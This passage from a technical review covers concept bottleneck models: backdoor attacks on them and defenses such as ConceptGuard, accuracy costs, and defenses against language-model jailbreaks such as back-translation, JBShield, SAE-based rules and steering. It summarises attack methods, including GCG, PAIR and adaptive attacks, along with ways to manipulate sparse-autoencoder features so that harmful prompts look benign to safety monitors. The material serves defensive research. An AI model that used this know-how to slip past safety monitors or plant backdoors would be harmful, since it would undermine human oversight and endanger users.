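An attacker who can only submit photographs needs an image that makes the concept predictor output the trigger. Lai and colleagues trained a network to produce such images, and 53.29% of them received the target label. This confirms that the attack can work from end to end, but it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 6 brightness levels per pixel value, and ordinary pixel attacks of similar size often succeed against undefended models that have no backdoor. The study lacks a control in which the same image generator is trained against a clean CBM.

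The backdoor was hard to detect from the model or its concept values. Neural Cleanse, a standard detection tool, flagged species 16 and 44, but the target was species 0. Three computer vision experts and GPT-4 with vision tried to separate 30 altered concept descriptions from 30 clean ones. The best human F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.674, compared with 0.667 for calling every description altered.

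A much simpler check, counting the images per species, should expose this particular attack. Each species makes up about 0.5% of the bird dataset, and CAT+ relabels every altered image as the target species. Altering 10% of the data makes that species about 21 times its normal size, and altering even 2% makes it about five times its normal size. An attacker could avoid this increase by altering only images that already belong to the target species, but the main experiments did not use that version.

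*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense called ConceptGuard. It sorts the concepts into groups with similar wording, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. A trigger confined to one group can corrupt only one vote. With four groups on the bird data and 5% of the training data altered, ConceptGuard reduced the success rate of CAT+ from 89.68% to 17.16%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 78.6%.

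ConceptGuard also comes with a guarantee, but it covers at most two trigger concepts, and the trigger in the test had 20. Each trigger concept can corrupt one group and turn a correct vote into a wrong one, which shrinks the winner's lead by two votes. With four groups, that lead is at most four votes.

The results also depend heavily on the number of groups. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animals, CAT+ succeeded 63.81% of the time without the defense, 5.36% with four groups and 67.54% with five. A weaker version of the attack succeeded 48.77% of the time with four groups and 10.54% with five. A designer who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot rely on a particular number of groups. An attacker who knows the groups could also spread the trigger across all of them.

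Keeping altered labels out of the training data is therefore safer. Concept labels often come from crowdworkers or public lists, so a designer should record who supplied each label, have a second source check a sample, and restrict later edits. A concept dictionary and the image encoder behind it need the same precautions. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* describes an attack whose trigger can be an ordinary concept in the picture. A small classifier scores how strongly each training image shows that concept, and the attacker alters only the image-text pairs that score above a threshold. This kind of attack does not require adding a sticker or noise to the photograph, so filtering out irrelevant edits does not remove the trigger.

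### Comparison with prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a label by matching parts of an image to stored examples, called prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the bird prototypes in such a network with pieces of car photographs and then retrained its last layer. One version still identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% before, but its explanations had become absurd. In a similar network, the main reason for identifying a least auklet, a small seabird, was the resemblance between its eye and a car headlight.

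They also planted backdoors in prototype networks that classify skin lesions and bone x-rays. A small patch in the corner of the image changed the diagnosis, while the explanation often stayed almost the same and did not point to the patch. On skin lesions, the best disguised version succeeded on 91.0% of images and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Baniecki and Biecek argue that CBMs resist the prototype swap because they store no image patches that could be replaced, and training ties each concept to human labels. Their argument about the design is sound, but they did not attack a CBM. They also expect backdoors to be easier to notice in a CBM, since a person can compare the named concepts with the picture. The later results for CAT+ make that less certain, although its reviewers had a slightly different task, judging the concept descriptions.

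A CBM is also vulnerable to a simpler version of the swap. The concept names are text attached to numbered outputs, so someone who can edit the list could exchange "striped wing" and "curved beak" without changing any predictions. The model's species accuracy would stay the same, but testing each concept on a few newly labeled photographs would reveal the exchange.

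## Counting the cost in accuracy

A concept bottleneck usually makes a model somewhat worse at classifying clean inputs. To measure the loss, researchers compare a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on the same pretrained backbone. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) took its concepts from the backbone itself. A sparse autoencoder found recurring features in the backbone's activations, and GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, named the features and labeled photographs for them. On average, about five concepts accounted for nearly all of a class's score. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) instead used concepts that a language model wrote for each dataset.

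| Images | Study | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 bird species | De Santis and colleagues | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | De Santis and colleagues | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | De Santis and colleagues | 79.4% | 72.8% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Tapli and colleagues | 91.3% | 82.3% | 9.0 |
| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | Tapli and colleagues | 47.3% | 33.6% | 13.7 |

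The loss in accuracy depends heavily on how the designer builds the bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% by distillation, which trains the label head to imitate the ordinary classifier's outputs. With a stronger backbone and a different source of concept scores, the loss on the same 100 classes shrank to 0.4 points.

### When a small loss is a bad sign

A bottleneck can preserve accuracy by failing to filter anything. Many recent CBMs compute their concept values with one linear layer, $W_c$, and their labels with another, $W_f$. For a feature vector $z$ from the backbone, the two layers collapse into one:

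$$\hat{y} = W_f W_c z = W z.$$

If there are at least as many independent concepts as features, the head can undo the concept layer and reproduce any linear classifier on $z$. A pixel attack on that classifier would work just as well on the CBM. Tapli and colleagues found that linear CBMs scored above 85% on the 100 ImageNet classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. After they added a nonlinear step to the concept predictor, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by roughly 25 points.

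Concept labels can cause the same problem. The method VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with random words, it still nearly matched the ordinary classifier on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. A designer should therefore repeat the accuracy test with meaningless concepts. If accuracy hardly changes, the model does not depend on what its concepts mean.

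### Four sources of lost accuracy

The ImageNet comparisons give only the total loss in accuracy. For CUB, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help separate the causes.

**The concepts may not determine the label.** Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. An image model could exceed this figure, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree that the model can use. The problem doesn't show up with the usual majority-vote labels, which give every species its own fixed description. Using those labels, a sequentially trained model in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached 73.8% accuracy with 112 concepts and 72.1% with 16.

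**The model may predict concepts wrongly.** *Measuring What Matters* isolates this cause by using robot drawings whose true concepts are all known. A CBM with the complete concept list scored 84.5%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. Correcting all its concepts raised the CBM to 92.0%, so wrong predictions explain its whole deficit. On CUB, a head given the true majority-vote concepts can identify every species, but the jointly trained CBM in the audit reached only 72.6% accuracy. That shortfall also comes from the predicted concepts, but much of it is probably because the species are hard to tell apart, which is a problem for an ordinary network too.

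Rounding discards differences between soft scores. Saralajew and colleagues fitted one linear classifier to a CBM's soft scores and another to the rounded ones. Rounding lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the CBM had learned from per-image labels and by 0.6 points when it had learned from majority-vote labels. Hard concepts therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on the standard version of CUB, where even a rounded description can identify the species.

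The residual may contain useful information. The closest measurement on CUB comes from concept embedding models, where a classifier trained on the concept vectors identified 75.0% of the birds and one trained on the concept scores alone identified 69.7%. With per-image labels, this 5.3-point gap grew to 16.3 points.

These losses overlap, so a designer cannot add them up. They also come from models that may recognize a species first and infer its concepts afterwards. To limit such inference, Saralajew and colleagues used a network that computes each feature from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to show the whole bird. The accuracy available from its concept scores was 43%, compared with 72% for a ResNet-50 that could use the whole image. Part of the drop may come from the weaker backbone, since the study did not test an ordinary classifier with the same small patches. Still, the result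 suggests that a filter relying on visible evidence for each concept could lose much more accuracy than the 3 points in the table.

Even with small patches, the network did not reliably predict concepts from the right body parts. With majority-vote labels, it often used the head as evidence for wing, body and tail concepts. Blurring the head reduced concept scores by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts reduced them by 0.135. An attacker could therefore disturb many concepts at once by changing the pixels around the head.

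### Why datasets with separable attributes look cheap

On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes, a CBM only has to detect whether a picture contains a red pill-shaped object. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.99 for a standard CBM on this task and 0.69 on CUB. The Shapes3d label follows exactly from the listed concepts, and every concept is easy to see, so the first two sources of loss are absent and soft scores or a residual can add little. RNPC's clean accuracy on the five-digit images has a similar explanation.

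Small concept errors also matter more when the label depends on many concepts. *Measuring What Matters* includes a task in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A single wrong concept makes a valid board look invalid. If each concept is wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^{27}.$$

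Suppose a label is correct only if all 27 concepts are correct, and concept errors are independent. An error rate of 1% per concept would then make 24% of labels wrong, and a rate of 3% would make 56% wrong. With only two concepts, the same error rates would make 2% and 6% of labels wrong. Bird species do not depend on every concept in this strict way, but similar species may differ in only a few concepts.

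The Sudoku task also shows that a bottleneck can improve a model. When the models could abstain but had to be 99% accurate on the boards they classified, the CBM classified 80% of the boards without human help and the ordinary network classified 3%. This is probably because the CBM learns the 27 checks separately, while the ordinary network has to learn the whole rule at once, but few image tasks have such an exact rule.

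*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that small bottlenecks come close to an ordinary classifier's accuracy on six image datasets, including flowers and skin lesions. None of the datasets has more than 102 classes, so the result may not extend to all of ImageNet. The method picks the concepts that best reproduce the ordinary classifier's outputs. This keeps accuracy high on unaltered images, but it could carry over the features that make the ordinary classifier easy to attack.

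### The price of concept labels

CUB's attribute labels took about 3.7 million judgments. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can replace most of this work. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways: compare the image's vector with the concept's, run an object detector that accepts text, or ask the model whether the concept is present.

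De Santis and colleagues paid about $0.16 per concept to have GPT-4.1 name the concept and label around 1,000 images. That comes to roughly $45 for their 278 bird concepts and $420 for their 2,648 ImageNet concepts. They estimate that labeling all of ImageNet with Grounding DINO, a text-guided object detector, would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

The labels vary greatly in quality. Debole and colleagues compared three models' labels with the datasets' own annotations. The first number in each cell is precision, and the second is recall.

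| Labeling model | Shapes3d | Celebrity faces | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on Shapes3d, the easiest dataset for a person, perhaps because they had seen few such artificial images. Grounding DINO's high scores on CUB may overstate how well it detects features. If it searched only for concepts assigned to each bird's species, as VLG-CBM normally does, its labels would agree with the majority-vote annotations even where the photograph does not show the feature. Saralajew and colleagues found that those annotations matched what annotators saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time.

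Average accuracy can also hide errors on the concepts that matter most. In the robot tests, a language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of concept questions correctly. But the expert's corrections improved the CBM 42% as much as perfect corrections would have, compared with 11% for the language model's. The language model did no better than chance at spotting knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Designers should therefore check the labels for each concept separately, especially for concepts with large weights in the head.

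A small amount of expert labeling can make concept predictions much more accurate. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) spread the labels from 340 bird photographs, 7% of the training set, to similar images. Their concept predictions had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 for three methods that relied on vision-language models alone. On skin lesions, the version with expert labels scored 0.66 or 0.67, compared with 0.42 for those three methods.

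### Comparison with adversarial training and purification

The published results do not allow a fair ranking of the three defenses at the same attack limit. The CBM's lead on CUB was measured at a much smaller limit than the CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training and DiffPure. In the most direct comparison, by Rasheed and colleagues, the ordinary network came out ahead after adversarial training.

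The defenses' computing requirements are easier to compare because they fall at different stages. Adversarial training with seven steps of PGD adds seven gradient computations to each training update, so training takes roughly eight times as much compute, but the finished model runs at normal speed. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it runs a large image generator many times for every input. A CBM adds one small layer, which takes almost no extra compute to run, and most of the added work is labeling the concepts. A sparse-coding filter solves a small optimization problem for every image.

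The measured benefit of a defense also depends on the attack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports an average gain of 7.51% in robust accuracy over earlier methods under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 1.17% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. A designer should judge a defense by its gain under the strongest attack available.

### A break-even rule

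Suppose a defense lowers clean accuracy by $d$ points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by $g$ points. If a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks, the defense improves overall accuracy when $pg > (1-p)d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{d+g}.$$

With $d = 2$ and $g = 20$, the break-even share of attacked inputs is 2/22, or about 9%. Among 1,000 inputs with 91 attacks, the defense would correct errors on about 18 attacked inputs and cause errors on about 18 clean ones.

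For a bird CBM, the 3-point clean loss measured by De Santis and colleagues and the 10.7-point gain measured by Rasheed and colleagues give a break-even share of 22%. This is a rough guide because the two figures come from different models. Under the weaker attacks, where the ordinary network stayed ahead, the CBM would be less accurate whatever the share of attacked inputs. Concept-based masking of stickers lost 1.9 points on clean images and gained 95.9 on patches covering 3% of the image, so it breaks even at about 2%, counting only patches that would have fooled the undefended classifier. An adaptive attack could reduce that gain. A defense that acts only on suspicious inputs, such as the threshold version in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, lowers the break-even share by bringing the clean loss $d$ close to zero.

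The rule treats all errors as equally serious. In face recognition at a secure door, rejecting an employee wastes a minute, while admitting an intruder may be a disaster. If a successful attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{d}{d+kg}.$$

With $k = 100$ and the same $d$ and $g$, the defense pays once about one input in 1,000 is an attack.

Attackers can also try again, which makes average robust accuracy misleading. Suppose a defense reduces the success rate of each attempt from 60% to 40%, and attempts are independent. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.99% without the defense and 99.4% with it, so the 20-point gain almost disappears. If the system blocks the attacker after two attempts, the chances are 84% and 64%, and the full 20-point gain remains.

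## Applying the method to jailbreaks in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The harmful request usually stays the same, but the attacker puts it in a story, adds a string of odd characters, or rewords it to look innocent. This resembles a semantic attack on an image, in which adding snow changes the picture but not the animal in it. If a filter could reduce the prompt to what the user wants, the model should refuse it as it refuses the plain request.

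Researchers have tried to build such a filter into the text of the prompt, the model's internal activations and the model's architecture. Most of their defenses are not bottlenecks in the sense that a CBM is. In a true bottleneck, the model answers from the reduced description $g(x)$ alone, so the answer is $f(g(x))$. The more common design puts a detector $D$ beside an unchanged model $M$:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{refusal} & \text{if } D(x) = 1, \\ M(x) & \text{if } D(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

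A prompt that gets past the detector reaches the model intact, whereas in a true bottleneck, anything that $g$ discards never reaches the part that writes the answer.

### Reducing the prompt to a plain request

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, work out the request from the model's answer instead of from the prompt. Their method has four steps:

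1. The model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the system sends a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second language model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have led to it. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The original model answers the guessed request.
4. If it refuses this time, the system refuses the user's prompt too. If not, the user receives the answer from step 1.

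Back-translation guesses the request from the model's answer. Attackers write the prompt but control the answer only indirectly, so the guessed request usually leaves out their stories and odd characters. Back-translation is still a detector, because the guessed request decides only whether the user gets an answer, and the answer itself comes from the full prompt.

*Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a true bottleneck. Its filter, IBProtector, uses a small language model to give each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability $\pi_t$ of staying in the prompt. It replaces the dropped tokens with periods, and the protected model receives only the result. Training rewards masks that preserve what the model needs for the expected answer, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. It also adds a penalty for each token, which at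 the default setting equals $1 - H(\pi_t)$ bits, where $H(\pi_t)$ is the uncertainty about whether the token stays. The penalty is zero if the token is kept half the time at random, and one bit if it is always kept or always dropped. The filter therefore learns to be certain only about tokens that matter to the answer. In a harmful prompt, those are mostly the words that reveal the harm. *SecurityLingua* (2025) also compresses prompts to expose the attacker's intention. These filters pass on a selection of the attacker's own words, so IBProtector is a bottleneck, but not one made of named concepts.

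Both teams tested Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023, against two well-known attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request. PAIR has another language model revise the prompt based on the target's replies. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack on Vicuna-13B | Without back-translation | With back-translation | Without IBProtector | With IBProtector |
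|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 2% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| PAIR, aimed at the undefended model | 92% | 6% | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| PAIR, aimed at the defended system | 92% | 44% | 92% | 52% |

Both defenses look much weaker in the last row, where the attacker could try prompts on the defended system and revise them. In each test, the attacker had up to 60 tries per request. The two defenses are hard to compare because the teams judged success differently. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so an answer rated 9 counted as blocked.

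Working from the answer rather than the prompt seems to help. When Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each prompt instead, PAIR attacks on the defended system still succeeded on 96% of requests to Vicuna.

IBProtector rarely caused false refusals. Vicuna answered 97.8% of 230 trivia questions without it and 96.5% with it. Wang and colleagues found that back-translation lowered the quality of answers to 80 harmless prompts from 6.80 to 6.34 on a scale from 1 to 10. Since the system returns the original answer unless it refuses, the drop probably comes mostly from false refusals. If a refusal turns an average answer into one rated 1, the drop corresponds to refusing about 8% of the prompts. The drop was larger before the team added a check that ignores a guessed request when it fits the answer poorly. Back-translation also increased the time per harmless prompt from 42 to 87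 seconds, but stopping the second answer after 20 tokens reduced this to 50.

Both filters can only give the model a clearer request, so they depend on the model to refuse it. Vicuna had relatively little safety training, so a current model might do better with the same filter. The filter would not help a model that answers harmful requests even when they are stated plainly.

### Finding a jailbreak in the activations

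A defender with access to the model's activations can look for concepts in them. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for a "toxic" concept, which marks harmful content, and a "jailbreak" concept, which marks pressure to comply. The method starts with 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful requests and 30 jailbreaks.

1. Record the model's activations at the last token of each prompt.
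2. Pair harmful requests with harmless prompts, subtract the activations, and take the main direction of the differences. This is the toxic direction, $v_t$. The same procedure with jailbreaks and plain harmful requests gives the jailbreak direction, $v_j$.
3. For a new prompt with activations $e$, compute how well it matches each direction:
$$s_t = \cos(e - \bar{e}_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(e - \bar{e}_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j).$$
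4. Flag the prompt if both scores pass their thresholds.
5. For a flagged prompt, add some of $v_t$ to the activations and subtract some of $v_j$, then let the model write its answer.

For each direction, JBShield uses the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most. It leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, so it is a detector with a steering step.

Zhang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters against nine attacks, including hand-written jailbreaks, automated searches, translations and encoded text. JBShield reduced the attacks' average success rate from 61% to between 2% and 3%. Mistral-7B remained the most vulnerable model, though its rate fell from 77% to 10%. JBShield's detector was right 95% of the time on average, compared with 62% for Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to recognize harmful content. This comparison favors JBShield,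 because the researchers gave it 30 examples of each attack before the test. When Zhang and colleagues used examples of one attack to detect another on Mistral-7B, accuracy usually stayed above 84%, but on one indirect attack it fell to about 75%.

The directions also suggest how jailbreaks work. On Mistral-7B, the words closest to the toxic direction include "caution" and "warning", even for many jailbreaks, while those closest to the jailbreak direction include "sure" and "yes". The model apparently still detects the harm, but the jailbreak pushes it more strongly to comply. For several attacks, however, the closest words were fragments with no clear meaning, so people could not always interpret these concepts.

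The tests with adaptive attacks probably understate how often such attacks can succeed. Zhang and colleagues built attacks that try to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. The highest success rate for any of them was 18%, on Vicuna-7B. Against the defended Mistral-7B, adaptive GCG succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GCG aimed at the same defended model. Knowledge of the defense should not make an attack weaker, so the adaptive version probably missed many prompts that would have worked.

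JBShield lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by less than 2%, but exam questions do not look like jailbreaks. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in 850 jailbreak prompts with a harmless one. The detector wrongly flagged 3% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2-7B, but 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, it would often flag elaborate role-play prompts written for an innocent purpose.

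### Rules over sparse autoencoder features

Two directions make a very short concept list, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers thousands of features that a designer can write rules about. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried this with *LLMSymGuard* on Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model. The system is also known as ConceptGuard, but it is unrelated to the backdoor defense of that name.

Aswal and Hudelot trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for 1,500 harmful prompts. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to be useful. Most of these responded to punctuation or stock phrases, which left 134 that responded to meaningful content, such as crime and evading the police. They then compared several rules for blocking a prompt. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of the 134 features fire strongly on the same token.

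| Safeguard | Harmful prompts stopped | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 39.2% | 0% |
| At least eight features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Any single feature | 92.8% | 91.2% |

The eight-feature rule cuts the share of harmful prompts that get through from 78.4% to 21.2%, but its false alarms would make it unusable for most services. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful, the rule stops about 8 of them and also blocks 214 harmless ones. The result may also somewhat overstate the rule's performance, since Aswal and Hudelot tried many thresholds and reported the best for each rule.

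The rules are easy to read but harder to interpret. Every one of the 134 features responded to several categories of harm, so an operator cannot tell from a rule whether it blocked a prompt for violence or for fraud. The SAE was also trained only on harmful prompts, which may explain why so many of its features fire on safe ones.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use SAE features to steer the model instead of blocking prompts. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak template around it:

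1. Encode the words of the request in both versions with an existing SAE. The words of the template itself do not count, only their effect on how the model represents the request.
2. Test each feature to see whether the templates shift it consistently, and rank the features that pass.
3. Compute the average shift $\Delta$ that takes the jailbreak version back to the plain one.
4. While the model writes, apply this shift to the top-ranked features.

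An SAE cannot rebuild the activations $h$ perfectly, so CC-Delta adds the reconstruction error back. Since the decoder is linear apart from a constant, everything except the shift then cancels:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}(m \odot \Delta) = h + v.$$

Here $m$ selects the features, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns features back into activations. The designer uses the concepts to find a good vector $v$, which is the same for every prompt. When the model runs, CC-Delta adds $v$ to the original activations and filters nothing out.

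Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, against twelve fixed attacks and PAIR. They chose the features using only five templates, yet CC-Delta also helped against attacks that reword the whole request. On all four models, it reduced usefulness less for the same gain in safety than the same kind of steering without SAE features. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on disturbed activations, reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but used about twice as much training data.

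The main drawback was a decline in instruction following, roughly in step with the gain in safety, while MMLU scores often barely changed. Since the jailbreak templates work partly by making the model more obedient, constantly pushing it in the opposite direction could well make it less obedient to everyone. The tests did not directly measure how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, which JBShield's results suggest are the harder case.

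### Building a concept layer into the model

A designer can also build concepts into the language model itself. One layer contains units that each represent a named concept. Training on labeled text ties each unit to its concept, and later layers use the units' values as input. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to text classification and generation, with uses that include unlearning a concept and reducing toxic language.

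For classification, this is a CBM with text in place of images, and the earlier tests for leakage and misleading gradients apply directly. Generation is harder because the model must choose each next token from tens of thousands. Concepts such as "polite" and "about work" don't specify whether a meeting is on Tuesday or Wednesday, so the model must get the day from extra information in the concept values or from other units beside the concepts. Both are forms of leakage, so setting "toxic" to zero removes the toxic content only if nothing else in the layer carries it.

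Reducing toxic language on ordinary prompts is also easier than stopping a jailbreak, because no attacker is searching for a prompt that brings the language back. A fair test would hold the concept "toxic" at zero in the finished model, attack the model, and count how often it still produced harmful answers. It would also need a control model without the concept layer, as in the comparisons on birds.

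### A useful answer can depend on any detail

The bird classifier returns one of 200 labels, so it can discard nearly everything in the photograph. A language model has no fixed set of answers, and its answer can depend on small details in the prompt. It needs almost every word of a letter to translate it, and the reason a 300-line program crashes may be a single missing bracket. The description "wants help with a harmless program" is enough to decide whether to help, but the model also needs the code itself to find the bug.

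The trivia questions used to test IBProtector make this problem easy to miss. A short question often remains clear after the filter replaces several of its words with periods, but a contract may lose an essential term if the filter replaces the "30" in "30 days". The reported 96.5% counts every question the model answered, correctly or not. A harmless user could get a confident answer about a slightly different contract, and it would still count as a success.

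Deciding whether to refuse is much closer to image classification, since it has only two outcomes. A designer could base that decision on a short list of concepts and give the model the full prompt only if the request passes. This keeps the answers useful but loses the main advantage of a bottleneck, which is that it discards whatever the concepts do not express. Because of this, snow that an attacker adds to an image may do no harm even if it goes undetected. With a concept-based gate, undetected parts of a prompt still reach the model if the request passes, so an attacker can look for harmful details that the concepts leave out.

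### Harm is not a fixed list of attributes

Traffic rules define a no-entry sign by its color, shape and symbol, but no similar list of concepts defines a harmful request, because the same concept can appear in a crime and in a safety lesson. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark that happens to share its name with the two defenses, contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign uses of 68 such concepts. It tests unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Four unlearning methods, tested on four models, reduced the models' memorized harmful knowledge but had limited success in suppressing a concept's harmful uses while preserving its benign ones.

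Designers of prompt filters face the same choice. A filter that treats "explosives" as harmful blocks a demolition engineer's prompts, and one that ignores the concept has to detect the danger from the rest of the prompt. Adding "intends to hurt someone" to the list of concepts would help, but jailbreaks are designed to hide or excuse that intent.

Jailbreaks also differ in the concepts they exploit. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that one attack may weaken a concept that another leaves alone, and that the same attack may work for one kind of harmful request and fail for another. Their method, LOCA, explains a single jailbreak at a time. It starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds, and matches up their tokens. It then looks for the token $i$ and SAE concept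 $v$ where copying the plain version's value into the jailbreak would do most to bring back the refusal. It estimates that effect as

$$\big(\nabla_{h_i} L \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i^{\text{jailbreak}}) \cdot v\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's prediction for the first word of its answer is from the one that led to the refusal. LOCA makes the change with the lowest value, recomputes the estimates and repeats.

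On a Llama chat model, six changes on average were enough to restore the refusal, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. The most important changes were to the words of the request in early layers, and mostly to punctuation and the formatting tokens after the user's message in later layers. LOCA cannot serve as a defense in this form because it needs the plain version of the request, and a defender who had that could ask the model to answer it instead.

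Kumar and Ahuja also cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which models represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. This agrees with JBShield's finding that the toxic concept is usually still present after the attack. Since models often recognize the harm but fail to refuse, a filter that only makes harm easier to recognize may address the wrong step.

These explanations can be right even though CC-Delta succeeded by using one push against many different attacks. A strong enough push toward refusal may stop a jailbreak without reversing whatever made it work. But the push also acts on prompts that contain no jailbreak, which fits the loss in instruction following that Assogba and colleagues measured.

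### How stable the concepts are under attack

A concept filter works only if an attacker can't easily manipulate the concepts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tested this for SAEs by searching for small changes to the input text that alter the active features. In most of their scenarios, tiny changes manipulated the concepts while barely affecting the language model's own activations.

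Suppose, for example, that an SAE feature switches on only when its input passes 1.0. An input of 0.98 gives a value of 0, and an input of 1.02 gives 1.02. A shift of just 0.04 along the feature's direction therefore adds a concept to the description. An SAE with tens of thousands of features is likely to have many close to their thresholds on any given prompt.

This is the language-model version of the corrupted x-ray explanation, where the concepts changed but the diagnosis did not. It is especially serious for detectors because, as Li and colleagues point out, an attacker could make a harmful prompt look benign to a safety system that reads SAE features while barely changing how the language model processes it. They conclude that current SAEs are not robust enough for monitoring language models without further denoising or processing.

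The defenses above are not equally exposed to manipulation of SAE features. Aswal and Hudelot's rules use the features of every prompt, so an attacker could try to keep the eighth feature just below its threshold. CC-Delta doesn't use features while it runs, so changing them has no direct effect on its push. An attacker would have to find a prompt that succeeds despite the push, which is the kind of prompt PAIR searches for.

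### Robots, whose dangerous actions form a shorter list

The method is more promising when a model controls a robot. A kitchen robot can do only a limited number of things, and its designers can list many of the dangerous objects and situations in advance. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

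Their method starts by having one model list the objects in the robot's training scenes, such as "bowl", "knife" and "gasoline". Another model writes example instructions for each object and rates its harmfulness $w_i$ from 0 to 1. Wen and colleagues record the robot model's activations on these instructions and use PCA to extract one direction per concept. The directions form a concept dictionary $D$. For each new instruction and image, a sparse-coding step like the one for CLIP finds the concept weights $z$, and the guard adds up the danger:

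$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i|.$$

If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the guard reduces the weights of the most dangerous concepts (the top eight by default) by 60%. It then adds the residual back. Everything else in the activations passes through, so this is not a true bottleneck either.

On a benchmark of household tasks with an added hazard, the guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the robot model OpenVLA from 84.7% to 7.8%. The model's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8%. With a safety prompt instead, 41.2% of attacks succeeded and the success rate on harmless tasks was 67.4%. The guard also reduced the success rate of BadRobot, a set of jailbreaks for robots, from 73.8% to 6.3% on one model and from 29.5% to 5.4% on another. It was less effective against RoboPair, an automated attack, whose success rate fell from 50.3% to 19.5%.

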